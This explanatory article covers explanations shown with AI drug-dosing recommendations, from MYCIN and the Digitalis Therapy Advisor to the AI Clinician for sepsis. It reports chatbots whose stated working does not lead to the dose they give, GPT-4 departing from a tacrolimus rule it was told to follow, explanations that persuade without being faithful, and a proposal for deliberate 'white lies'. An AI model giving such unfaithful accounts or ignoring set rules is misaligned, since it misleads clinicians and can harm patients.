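# Explanations for clinicians using AI drug-dosing recommendations

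## What a dosing recommendation is and what an explanation should do

A dosing recommendation is a specific amount or rate of a drug that software proposes for one patient, such as eight units of insulin before dinner. Hospitals use such software for drugs including antibiotics, insulin and those that stop the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. A clinician decides whether to approve, change or reject the recommendation.

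Many of these systems also show an explanation of why they made the recommendation. It may be a rule, a ranking of the patient data that most influenced the recommendation, or a paragraph of prose. The usual argument for explanations is that they help clinicians catch a bad dose before the patient gets it. But an explanation can also make a bad dose look well founded, and a doctor with a patient in shock may not have time to read it.

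### From patient data to a prescription

Bayraktar, Kaşıkcı and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective feasibility study evaluating the implementation of model-informed precision dosing*, followed 41 critically ill children in a Turkish hospital who were on vancomycin or amikacin, two antibiotics whose effective doses are close to harmful ones. When software guided vancomycin dosing, a clinical pharmacist entered the child's age, weight, height and serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) into a program. The program used these to predict how fast the child would clear the drug. After the laboratory measured the drug level in the child's blood, the program corrected its estimate and computed a dose to reach the target exposure. The pharmacist checked that dose against the maximum in a drug reference and took it to the physicians on the ward round, who made the final decision.

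A physician who approves the recommendation prescribes the dose as it stands. One who changes it chooses another dose with the recommendation in mind, and one who rejects it prescribes what they would have prescribed without it. Changing and rejecting are hard to tell apart in practice, because a doctor who had no dose in mind beforehand cannot say how much the software influenced them. Approval doesn't necessarily show reliance on the software either. For some of the children whom Bayraktar and colleagues assigned to the software, its dose matched the standard one throughout, so a physician could follow it exactly without relying on it.

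### How software arrives at a dose

The simplest dosing method is a fixed rule. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* (Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues, 2026) uses the Mayo Clinic's rule for tacrolimus, an anti-rejection drug. If the blood level is in the target range, the clinician keeps the dose the same. If it is outside the range, the clinician changes the total daily dose by a percentage that depends on how far outside it is, and rounds to the nearest half milligram. If the level is very high, the clinician withholds one dose and measures again within 24 to 48 hours. The rule itself explains the recommended dose, and anyone who has the rule can redo the calculation.

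Drug-concentration models, like the vancomycin program above, start with typical values for patients of a given age, weight and kidney function, then adjust them towards the levels measured in the individual patient. This is called Bayesian dosing because the adjustment follows Bayes' rule. Alghamdi (2026), in *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice*, found 15 studies of such software in everyday care, 11 of them on vancomycin. The Turkish program also rated how well its model fitted each measured level. Of the ten children whose vancomycin it guided, two had a poor fit at the first measurement. A poor fit is a sign of a possible problem with that child's dose, though it doesn't explain why the program recommended it.

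A learned policy is derived from past hospital records rather than from a rule or a model of the body. An algorithm uses the records to estimate which doses, in which patient states, led to the best long-term results. The AI Clinician, a system for sepsis, works this way. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* explains that it would be unethical to let the algorithm try out doses on patients, so developers must both train and evaluate it on old records, and the evaluation deserves little confidence where the policy departs from what clinicians actually did.

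With learned systems, an explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what actually produced the recommendation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that predicts insulin doses and a separate calculation that lists the ten factors that most raised or lowered each dose. Some early explanations made no medical sense. One counted a rise in a patient's glucose after an insulin cut as a reason to give less insulin. The team added medical constraints to the explanation calculation, and the overlap with the factors that experts picked rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the constraints didn't change the network, so if it had lowered a dose for an absurd reason, a doctor would now be less likely to find out.

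Language models write the dose and the reasons for it as one stretch of text. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested six free chatbots on three kidney cases in the summer of 2025 (newer models have since replaced them). When one investigator entered the same prompt three times, the highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by an average of 50% for the most consistent chatbot and 469% for the least consistent. One answer worked through the equations correctly for a ten-kilogram child, but none of its steps led to the dose it gave, 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day. The literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg. Putting a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Bizer and colleagues told GPT-4 to follow the tacrolimus rule, and it did so in 72.9% of 288 simulated cases, or 91.7% after they tightened the instructions.

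### Why a dose is hard to check

Bizer and colleagues could count errors because they had a rule to judge decisions against, but dosing decisions usually have no such rule. A biopsy or a later scan will often settle whether a diagnosis was right, whereas a dose is a point on a scale and nearby doses may be nearly as good. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians each decided how to support the circulation of patients in several difficult written cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Without AI advice, their choices covered an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, and they chose the option that a panel of five experts had rated best 47.1% of the time. About half the decisions may have been poor, or the panel's favourite may have been one of several defensible choices. Written cases can't settle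 which, because no patient received any of the treatments.

Patient outcomes give only limited evidence of whether a recommended dose was right. Each patient gets one dose, usually alongside several other treatments, and nobody sees what a different dose would have done. *Chronic Kidney Disease-Mineral and Bone Disorder Management in 4D* identifies this lack of a known correct answer as a central problem in building software that guides treatment over time. For some drugs, blood tests allow a partial check, such as measuring vancomycin levels, or glucose after insulin. But even a level on target is only a proxy for the outcome the doctor cares about.

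Even when experts disagree about the best dose, they can agree that a recommendation is unsafe because it would seriously underdose or overdose the patient. Researchers therefore mix unsafe recommendations with safe ones and observe how doctors respond, as Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) did in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

### Persuasion and judgement

If the software shows only a number, the clinician can compare it with the dose they had in mind. If the two agree, there is little to decide. If they differ, the software has either picked up something the clinician missed or made a mistake, and the clinician can't tell which from the number alone. They can only go by how much they trust the system as a whole. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* quotes some researchers who find this acceptable and argue that rigorous validation achieves the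 goals of explanation more directly. But even if validation showed that 90 doses in 100 are safe, the clinician still wouldn't know whether the dose on the screen is one of the other ten.

Nagendran and colleagues describe the hope that doctors will use explanations to "debug" the AI's advice. For example, if the explanation shows that a recommendation was based on a very low blood pressure reading, a doctor who knows the sensor had slipped can reject the recommendation. But explanations also reassure doctors, and Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation may be persuasive while giving little evidence that the output is dependable.

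An invented example shows how far apart the two effects are. Software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are safe and 10 unsafe. Without an explanation, clinicians accept 80% of the safe doses and 40% of the unsafe ones. Explanation A raises these rates to 95% and 55%. Explanation B raises the first to 85% and cuts the second to 10%. (The halves in the table are averages over many such batches.)

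| Invented example | Safe doses accepted (of 90) | Unsafe doses accepted (of 10) | All doses accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 4 | 76 | 78 |
| Explanation A | 85.5 | 5.5 | 91 | 90 |
| Explanation B | 76.5 | 1 | 77.5 | 85.5 |

Explanation A only persuades clinicians to accept more doses. It doesn't help them tell safe doses from unsafe ones, because the gap between the acceptance rates for safe and unsafe doses is 40 points both before and after. Explanation B widens that gap to 75 points. Yet anyone who looked only at overall acceptance would conclude that A worked and B did almost nothing. A harmful explanation could even produce the same overall acceptance as B. If it left acceptance of safe doses at 80% and raised acceptance of unsafe doses to 55%, clinicians would still accept 77.5 doses in total, but 5.5 of them would be unsafe instead of 1.

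Counting right decisions (safe doses accepted plus unsafe doses rejected) does not fix the comparison. A still comes out ahead, because unsafe doses are rare and the count treats every error as equally bad. Compared with no explanation, A leads clinicians to accept 13.5 more safe doses and 1.5 more unsafe ones, so it does net harm if accepting an unsafe dose is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one. That threshold seems easy to exceed for a drug that can kill at the wrong rate. Rejecting a safe dose often does little harm, because the clinician then prescribes a sensible dose of their own.

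Outside medicine, explanations have mostly made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 people judged reviews or answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them agree with the AI more often, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, with almost no net change. Earlier studies had reported gains from explanations, but their AI was more accurate than the people using it, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), explanations also made 240 people pricing used cars follow the AI's advice more, whether or not it was correct. Their decisions became more accurate, but the AI was right three times in four, so more agreement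 alone could have produced that gain.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers counter-evidence, but it ties the reduction in overreliance to people making the effort to verify the AI's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that explanations rarely help unless they let people verify the answer. A doctor cannot verify a dose that has no known right answer the way a reader can verify the solution to a puzzle. Doctors can still usefully check the inputs, the arithmetic and whether the stated reasons fit the patient, though a ranking of influential patient data supports only part of that checking.

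Studies with clinicians have more mixed results, and some are hard to interpret for the reason the table shows. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (a 2026 review) describes one in which explanations improved a combined score for agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Explanation A would improve that score too. He et al. found that eight clinicians' insulin doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.14 units unaided, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, though the clinicians' confidence rose at each stage, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. When the team secretly substituted scrambled explanations, the benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. So the explanations' content mattered, and the clinicians did not reliably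 reject the scrambled ones.

### Measuring how far clinicians follow

Overreliance is accepting the system's answer when it is wrong or inferior. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) measures it as the share of such answers that the person also gave. In the invented example, this rate is 40% without an explanation, 55% with A and 10% with B. The rate includes cases where the person would have made the same mistake alone, so it is most informative alongside a comparison group without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the opposite error, rejecting good advice, underreliance. In the example, its rate is 20% without an explanation, 5% with A and 15% with B.

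Clinicians can accept many incorrect AI recommendations and also reject a substantial share of correct ones. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and 9 physicians judge AI recommendations for invented patients. The clinicians accepted 50% of the incorrect recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. On average, they reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations, but often accepted them anyway.

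Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without looking for evidence against it. It is one route to overreliance, but a doctor who searches hard for such evidence and still accepts a bad dose has also overrelied. The term comes from aviation research. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cites a radiology study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

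A mammogram rating is a category, and a reader either adopts it or does not. With a dose a doctor can move part of the way, and researchers measure the movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels), at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The software recommends 0.30 and the doctor settles on 0.15. The doctor has moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. The weight is undefined if the doctor's first dose equals the recommendation, because the formula then divides by zero. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimating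 how likely patients were to die soon gave an algorithm's advice a mean weight of 0.44 and another clinician's advice 0.31.

A high weight is desirable only if the advice was good. If the software in the noradrenaline example had recommended 0.90 by mistake, the same weight of 0.25 would have taken the doctor to 0.30, three times the dose they first chose. The measure therefore needs separate figures for safe and unsafe recommendations, as the acceptance rate does.

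## The Digitalis Therapy Advisor and MYCIN: explanation in the first dosing programs

In the 1970s, researchers began building programs that could explain a drug recommendation to a doctor. Two of the best known were the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built to advise on the heart drug digitalis, and MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on antibiotics. Both ran on medical knowledge that people had written by hand, unlike learned systems, which have no written rules to display.

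### Why digitalis

Digitalis is a group of drugs, originally from the foxglove plant, that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. Silverman's MIT master's thesis, *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor* (1974), describes the first version of the program and estimates that one in five hospital patients received digitalis. In some studies, as many as 20% of patients on the drug had toxic reactions, and some of them died.

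A helpful dose of digitalis is close to a toxic one, and both vary from patient to patient. Low potassium, high calcium or damaged heart muscle makes the heart more sensitive to the drug. The drug also stays in the body longer when the kidneys are failing. Digoxin, the most common form, has a half-life of about 1.6 days with normal kidneys and 4.4 days with no kidney function. Poisoning is easy to miss. It causes nausea, but very sick patients are often nauseous anyway, and extra heartbeats can come from too much digitalis or from the heart failure the doctor is treating. Silverman warns that doctors sometimes mistake a toxic effect for a benefit.

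Earlier digitalis programs worked from formulas. One, by Roger Jelliffe, computed a starting dose from weight and kidney function and left the doctor to adjust it. Another, by Lewis Sheiner, corrected the dose using measured blood levels, much as vancomycin software does now. Silverman objected to Sheiner's program because a given blood level doesn't affect every patient in the same way, and because doctors who couldn't follow the statistics might not trust the result.

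### Setting a dose and revising it

Silverman worked with two cardiologists to identify which facts a specialist uses and in what order. The program prompted the user for those facts one by one, computed a first dose, and prompted for the patient's response before continuing.

The thesis demonstrates this on an invented patient, a man with heart failure, a fast irregular heartbeat, low blood oxygen and about 30% of normal kidney function. The program started from a target of 0.625 mg of digoxin in the body and cut it to about 0.44 mg to allow for his weight and sensitivity to the drug. It recommended a first dose of 0.25 mg, a report on his response before any second dose, and later about 0.1 mg a day to replace what his body cleared. The cuts were cautious because a doctor can correct an underdose by giving more, while an overdose can poison the patient.

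The program already gave reasons in a small way. When the user chose tablets, it replied that an intravenous dose would be preferable because the heart rate was above 140. The user chose tablets again, and the program accepted the choice.

In the second half of the demonstration, four hours later, the patient has received 0.5 mg by mistake. His heart rate has fallen to 92, which meets the goal of getting it below 100, but he is having bursts of extra heartbeats. The program rated benefit and toxicity each as none, some or full, which gave nine possible states, each with its own next step. For some benefit and no toxicity, it recommended slightly more digitalis. For no benefit and no toxicity, it told the doctor to check that the patient was taking and absorbing the drug. This patient had full benefit and full toxicity, so the program recommended stopping digitalis until the toxic signs subsided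 and correcting his low oxygen, then slowly returning him to just below the level that had poisoned him.

The MIT group also had the program follow a series of patients on a cardiology service while clinicians managed their treatment (Gorry, Silverman and Pauker, 1978, *Capturing clinical expertise*). Every patient who developed toxicity had received more digitalis than the program would have recommended. This result is encouraging, but it would also be true of a program that recommended too little for everyone. Because the clinicians chose the doses, the trial couldn't show how they would have responded to the program's advice, with or without an explanation.

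### Restating the steps

Silverman called explanation an essential part of the program, because people needed to see the reasoning to test whether its conclusions were appropriate. But the 1974 version had no explanation facility. *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (Swartout, 1977) described one for a new version written in OWL, an English-like programming language developed at MIT. The facility translated into English both the program's code and a record of what the code had done for a particular patient.

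Swartout generated explanations directly from the program's code, partly because programmers write documentation separately and then forget to update it. Such explanations can't go out of date in this way, and they are faithful to what the program does.

The program's handling of calcium shows the limits of such explanations. When asked how it checked for sensitivity due to calcium, the program displayed a rule: if the patient's calcium was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons for a reduction. A doctor could work out from this that the dose would fall by a quarter, and could check the calcium reading. But the answer didn't explain why high calcium called for less digitalis. A doctor who typed "why?" when the program asked for the calcium level learned only that it was checking calcium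 as part of checking sensitivities, which was a step in beginning therapy.

Some of the 1977 answers included medical reasons, for instance that a newly regular pulse in a patient with atrial fibrillation may be a sign of toxicity. Swartout had typed those passages in beforehand, so someone could change the code without updating the text, which was the problem he wanted to avoid.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask him questions aloud. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reports three kinds of question from the transcripts, without a formal analysis. Some users asked how the program had calculated something, such as a target that was lower than they expected, and the existing explanations could answer that. Others asked for a justification. When one user asked why the program recommended a temporary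 reduction, Swartout explained, as the program could not have, that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

The remaining questions were about what the program's wording meant. When the program asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, one user wondered whether "stable" included kidneys that were abnormal but not changing, which it did. This confusion could have affected the dose, because in Silverman's design the program estimated kidney function differently for stable and unstable patients. Explaining the rules would not have helped a doctor who had misread the question, and Swartout's later system did not address such misunderstandings either.

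### Keeping the reasons

The programmer who writes a dosing program knows the reasons behind its calculations, but the program can compute the right dose without containing those reasons. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) therefore had a second program write the dosing program and record its reasoning as it did so.

The second program, XPLAIN, started from a set of medical facts and a set of general methods. The facts included that high calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a deadly rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. One of the methods was to give less of a drug when the patient has a finding that contributes to the same danger as the drug. XPLAIN searched the facts for findings that fitted this method, found high calcium and low potassium among others, and wrote a dose reduction for each.

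When a doctor asked why the program asked for the calcium level, XPLAIN could look up the method and facts that had produced that step. Its explanation was that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart prone to the same disturbance, so the program would reduce the dose if calcium was high. XPLAIN could also still restate the program's steps. In one example, the patient's calcium was 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplied the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

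This was a real advance, but the justification covered only the direction of the change. The medical facts did not imply a cut of 20% rather than 10% or 40%. When XPLAIN needed such a number while writing a program, it prompted the developer to supply one. The older program had used a threshold of 10 and a factor of 0.75, and the same account of calcium and the heart would have supported those numbers equally well. A doctor could read a sound reason for reducing digitalis but could not tell from it whether the reduction was the right size. That is a serious gap for a dosing recommendation, because the doctor has to approve the size of the dose.

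Still, one error came to light only when Swartout had to give medical reasons for the program's steps. The old program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a factor that made patients more sensitive to digitalis, and it cut the dose by a third. Its explanation described this step accurately but did not expose the mistake. XPLAIN, however, would combine several reductions only if the facts showed that their causes were additive, and myxedema did not meet this condition. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug builds up. It therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the drug leaves the body. As a developer, Swartout had time to search the literature, which a doctor deciding on a dose may not have.

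Swartout judged XPLAIN's explanations better by comparing them with the old ones, not by testing them on doctors. The system could anticipate and assess toxicity, but it lacked a model of how the body clears digitalis and rules for adjusting the dose to the patient's response.

One of his ideas for extending it was to tell the doctor how much a detail mattered. If the program recommended a dose in three hours and it was 11 pm, following it exactly would mean waking the patient at 2 am, although a few hours make little difference with a drug that stays in the body so long. A doctor who knew this could change the time without worrying.

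Swartout also suggested letting the program tell "white lies", as teachers do. A newer version of the advisor reduced the dose gradually as potassium fell. The program would first describe the older, simpler rule, which cut the dose by a fixed amount when potassium was below a threshold, and then explain the actual method. A doctor who stopped reading after the first explanation would be misinformed about the dose.

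### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford with colleagues, helped doctors identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and choose drugs against them. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. Under one rule, an organism that is rod-shaped, Gram-negative and grows without oxygen may be *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from the question to be settled, found rules that could answer it, and prompted the doctor for any missing facts.

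A doctor who didn't see the point of a question could type WHY. MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply, with the conditions it had already established and the conclusion that would follow. Typing WHY again moved up a level and showed what that conclusion was needed for. HOW went in the other direction. The doctor named a conclusion, and MYCIN listed the rules that had led to it. If MYCIN had concluded that an organism might be *Bacteroides*, HOW would display the rule above, and the doctor could check whether the laboratory had reported a rod.

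These answers were easier to read than the digitalis program's bookkeeping, because each rule was a piece of medical knowledge that a specialist might state. But they too restated the program's steps, without the biology that made the rules true. Swartout points out that William Clancey, a computer scientist on the MYCIN team, had found much the same problem with explanations from rule-based systems.

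The commands also could not at first explain the choice of drugs, which a prescriber would most want explained. MYCIN's explanations depended on its rules, but the procedure that chose the drugs was originally written as ordinary program code. According to *Explanation as a Topic*, a chapter in the team's own account of the project, Clancey set out to turn that procedure into a form that the explanation routines could use. *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes the new version, which kept records of its decisions so that it could explain what it had done and why the outcome was not different. A doctor who had expected another drug could find out what had counted against it. This is often more useful than a list of points in favour of the program's choice, because it addresses the alternative the doctor is considering.

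The main criteria in the revised procedure came from expert physicians, although the procedure did not imitate how a physician works through a case. According to the chapter, other physicians would plausibly find the criteria sensible.

### What physicians said they wanted

The MYCIN team assumed from early on that doctors would not accept a program that couldn't explain itself. Almost ten years later, they tested this assumption in a survey of 200 physicians, which Randy Teach and Shortliffe published in 1981. *Explanation as a Topic* reports that the physicians considered good explanations the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

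The result helps explain why researchers put so much work into explanation. But it is evidence about what would make a program acceptable, not about whether explanations helped doctors catch wrong doses. The digitalis work did not test that either. Swartout's sessions with students and fellows collected only their questions, and the cardiology trial compared the program's doses with those clinicians had given.

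## The AI Clinician: how a learned system picks a dose and what can be explained

Swartout's XPLAIN could give a medical reason for lowering a digitalis dose, but a person had to specify how much to lower it. A learned system works out the amount from patient records, without anyone writing down a medical reason for it. The best-known learned system for drug doses is the AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis.

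Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In septic shock, its severe form, blood pressure falls so low that the organs get too little blood, and more than 40% of patients die in hospital. Doctors raise blood pressure with fluids, which fill the circulation, and with vasopressors. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional sequence, in which doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and start a vasopressor if the patient is still in shock.

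After those first steps, doctors have less guidance. Too much fluid can damage the organs, and high doses of noradrenaline can strain the heart, so doctors keep adjusting both, often from hour to hour. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* that the best doses for an individual patient remain unknown. A developer therefore has no list of correct doses to train a system on.

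### From hospital records to a dose

The AI Clinician gets around this with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards and penalties which actions tend to lead to good long-term results. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, 80% of them for training. They divided up to 72 hours of data around the start of each patient's sepsis into 4-hour steps, each with 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and the drugs the patient had received.

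A clustering algorithm sorted all these steps into 750 groups with similar measurements. Each group is a "state", and the system treats all patients in the same state alike.

The researchers then divided the treatments into five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. One level of each was a dose of zero, and the other four each held a quarter of the non-zero doses in the records. The third vasopressor level, for instance, ran from 0.08 to 0.22 micrograms of noradrenaline (or the equivalent) per kilogram per minute. When the system selects a level, it recommends the median dose in that level.

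For every state and action, the researchers counted how many patients had moved to each other state, died, or been discharged four hours later. They dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times, to limit the system to treatments that doctors had used reasonably often. They set a reward of 100 for a patient's survival and a penalty of 100 for a death.

From these counts the algorithm computed a Q-value for each action in each state. The Q-value estimates the long-run result of giving that dose now and following the system's recommendations afterwards. As long as the patient's stay continues, it is

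Q(state, dose) = 0.99 × sum over next states of (chance of moving there × value of being there)

The value of a next state is its highest Q-value, and the factor of 0.99 makes later results count slightly less. When the stay ends, the reward or penalty replaces the next state's value. Because each Q-value depends on others, the algorithm starts with a random dose for each state, computes the values, switches every state to its best dose and repeats until nothing changes.

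The finished system is in effect a table with 750 rows, one for each patient state, and 25 columns, one for each dose. To make a recommendation, it finds the state that best fits the patient's latest measurements and picks the dose with the highest Q-value in that row.

### Two doses with almost the same score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 earlier patients in a certain state received a little fluid with noradrenaline at 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Four hours later, 80 of them were in a stable state with a value of 80, and 20 were in a worse state with a value of 20. Another 100 received more fluid and noradrenaline at only 0.04. Of these, 79 reached the stable state and 21 the worse one. The two Q-values are:

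0.99 × (0.80 × 80 + 0.20 × 20) = 67.3

0.99 × (0.79 × 80 + 0.21 × 20) = 66.7

The table adds two other treatments. Since survival scores 100 and death −100, a Q-value converts roughly into a chance of survival: add 100 and divide by 200. (This ignores the factor of 0.99.)

| Fluid over 4 hours | Noradrenaline (micrograms/kg/min) | Q-value | Rough chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mL | 0.15 | 67.3 | 83.7% |
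| 350 mL | 0.04 | 66.7 | 83.4% |
| 350 mL | none | 58.0 | 79.0% |
| 100 mL | 0.30 | 41.0 | 70.5% |

The system would recommend 100 mL of fluid and noradrenaline at 0.15. A doctor who saw only that would not know that a treatment with more fluid and about a quarter of the noradrenaline scored almost the same. If one more patient on the recommended treatment had got worse, the two would have tied. A doctor who had planned the lower-noradrenaline treatment and one who had planned noradrenaline at 0.30 would see the same recommendation, but the first has almost no reason to change the plan, while the second has a strong reason, provided the estimates are sound.

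Near-ties between treatments seem to be common. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records of 18,143 patients and found that it often gave several treatments similar Q-values.

### Four kinds of explanation

For an experiment in a simulated intensive care ward, Festor and colleagues wrote four kinds of explanation that such a system could realistically show. One described in words the gap between the Q-value of the recommended dose and those of the alternatives. In the example above, it might describe the recommendation as only marginally better than more fluid with less noradrenaline, but much better than noradrenaline at 0.30. This explanation is faithful because the system picks the dose by comparing Q-values, but it can't reveal errors in the Q-values themselves. If doctors gave high doses mainly to patients who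 were sicker than the records show, high doses will look worse than they are, and the gap will be misleadingly wide.

Another explanation gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of death. A doctor can understand "the risk falls from 21% to 16%" more easily than a rise in Q-value from 58 to 67. But Festor and colleagues used short-term mortality, while the AI Clinician chooses doses using a reward based on survival at 90 days. A short-term figure would therefore not explain why the system chose the dose. The same dose can improve one outcome and worsen the other, for example when extra fluid improves blood pressure today and harms the organs later.

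A system can also show similar cases. In this experiment, these were the three training examples that most influenced the recommendation. The doctor might notice that all three patients were much younger than the current one. But their outcomes are weak evidence about the dose. Even if only 70% of patients given a treatment survived, three picked at random would all survive about one time in three.

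Similar cases make a better explanation when the system works by comparing cases. The newer sepsis model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' care, splits them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Showing the doctor those death rates would give the real reason for the recommendation. It would also show how little evidence there can be for a recommendation. If only ten of the 100 had received a treatment, one more death would raise its estimated death rate by ten percentage points.

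The remaining kind, feature importance, listed the five pieces of patient data that contributed most. A common way to compute such a list is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which splits a model's output for one patient into contributions that add up exactly:

output for this patient = average output + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + … + contribution n

Take an invented model that estimates the probability that a patient belongs in a certain state, using only blood pressure and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). Its average output is 0.10. Given only this patient's low blood pressure, it would output 0.40. Given only the high lactate, it would output 0.20, and given both, 0.80. Blood pressure thus adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes after lactate. SHAP takes the average over the possible orders, 0.45. Lactate adds 0.10 or 0.40,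 an average of 0.25. The sum is then

0.80 = 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.25

A doctor would see a longer bar for blood pressure than for lactate. The bars account for the whole output, but they don't show that 0.30 of the 0.70 rise above the average came from the two readings occurring together. They also don't show whether the model treated either reading correctly.

### Explaining the group instead of the dose

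A SHAP calculation can be correct without explaining how the AI Clinician chose a dose. The AI Clinician assigns the patient to a state and then looks up the best dose for that state. Sivaraman and colleagues applied SHAP to a second set of models, one per state, which they trained to predict from the patient's data whether the patient was in that state. They did this because the methods designed for reinforcement learning needed either a different way of training the system or an accurate model of how patients respond to treatment, and because grouping patients into states has a large effect on which dose the system recommends.

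But the resulting chart shows only why the patient belongs in the group. If someone scrambled every Q-value in the table so that the same state led to a potentially fatal dose, the SHAP chart would show the same sensible bars for blood pressure and lactate. One clinician in the study wanted to know why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, should favour fluids over vasopressors, but the chart had no information about that.

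Sivaraman and colleagues also mention that their combination of model and SHAP gave simpler and more clinically sensible charts than the others they tried. If the grouping itself relied on something odd, a sensible chart would hide it. The medical constraints that He and colleagues put on their insulin explanations carry the same risk.

The original AI Clinician had a similar gap. Its developers trained one model to predict when doctors gave a drug and another to predict when the AI Clinician recommended it, then ranked the patient data that mattered most in each. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues defend this as a way to compare doctors' decisions with the AI Clinician's, but agree that it does not explain the recommendation for an individual patient. The models also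 predicted only whether the drug would be given or recommended, not the dose, which a doctor must also decide.

None of the four kinds of explanation would show a doctor where the exact number came from. A recommended noradrenaline dose of 0.15 might represent a level running from 0.08 to 0.22, and the calculation does not favour 0.15 over 0.10. Because most 4-hour steps in the records involved little fluid, the third of the five fluid levels in Sivaraman and colleagues' version was only 75 mL over four hours, while the traditional opening dose for a 70 kg patient is at least 2,100 mL. A note that the figure was the midpoint of a broad band would probably have helped doctors more than another bar chart.

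### What the critics doubted

An explanation of a Q-value is less useful if the Q-value is unreliable, and critics doubted that the AI Clinician's Q-values were reliable enough. Its developers had tested it on records from 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of its policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' actual treatment at 56.9. No patient had been treated on the system's advice, so they had to estimate the value of its policy from patients whose doctors had happened to give similar treatment.

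The researchers used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment agreed with the system's recommendations. Suppose doctors chose the recommended dose 20% of the time. The researchers treated the system as choosing it 99% of the time, so each agreement multiplies the patient's weight by 0.99/0.20, or about 5. The other 24 actions share the remaining 1%, so if the doctor chose one that doctors use 40% of the time, the weight is multiplied by about 0.001. In this example, a patient whose doctor agreed at every step counts nearly 5,000 times as much as one whose doctor disagreed once. A small, unrepresentative group of patients can therefore dominate the estimate.

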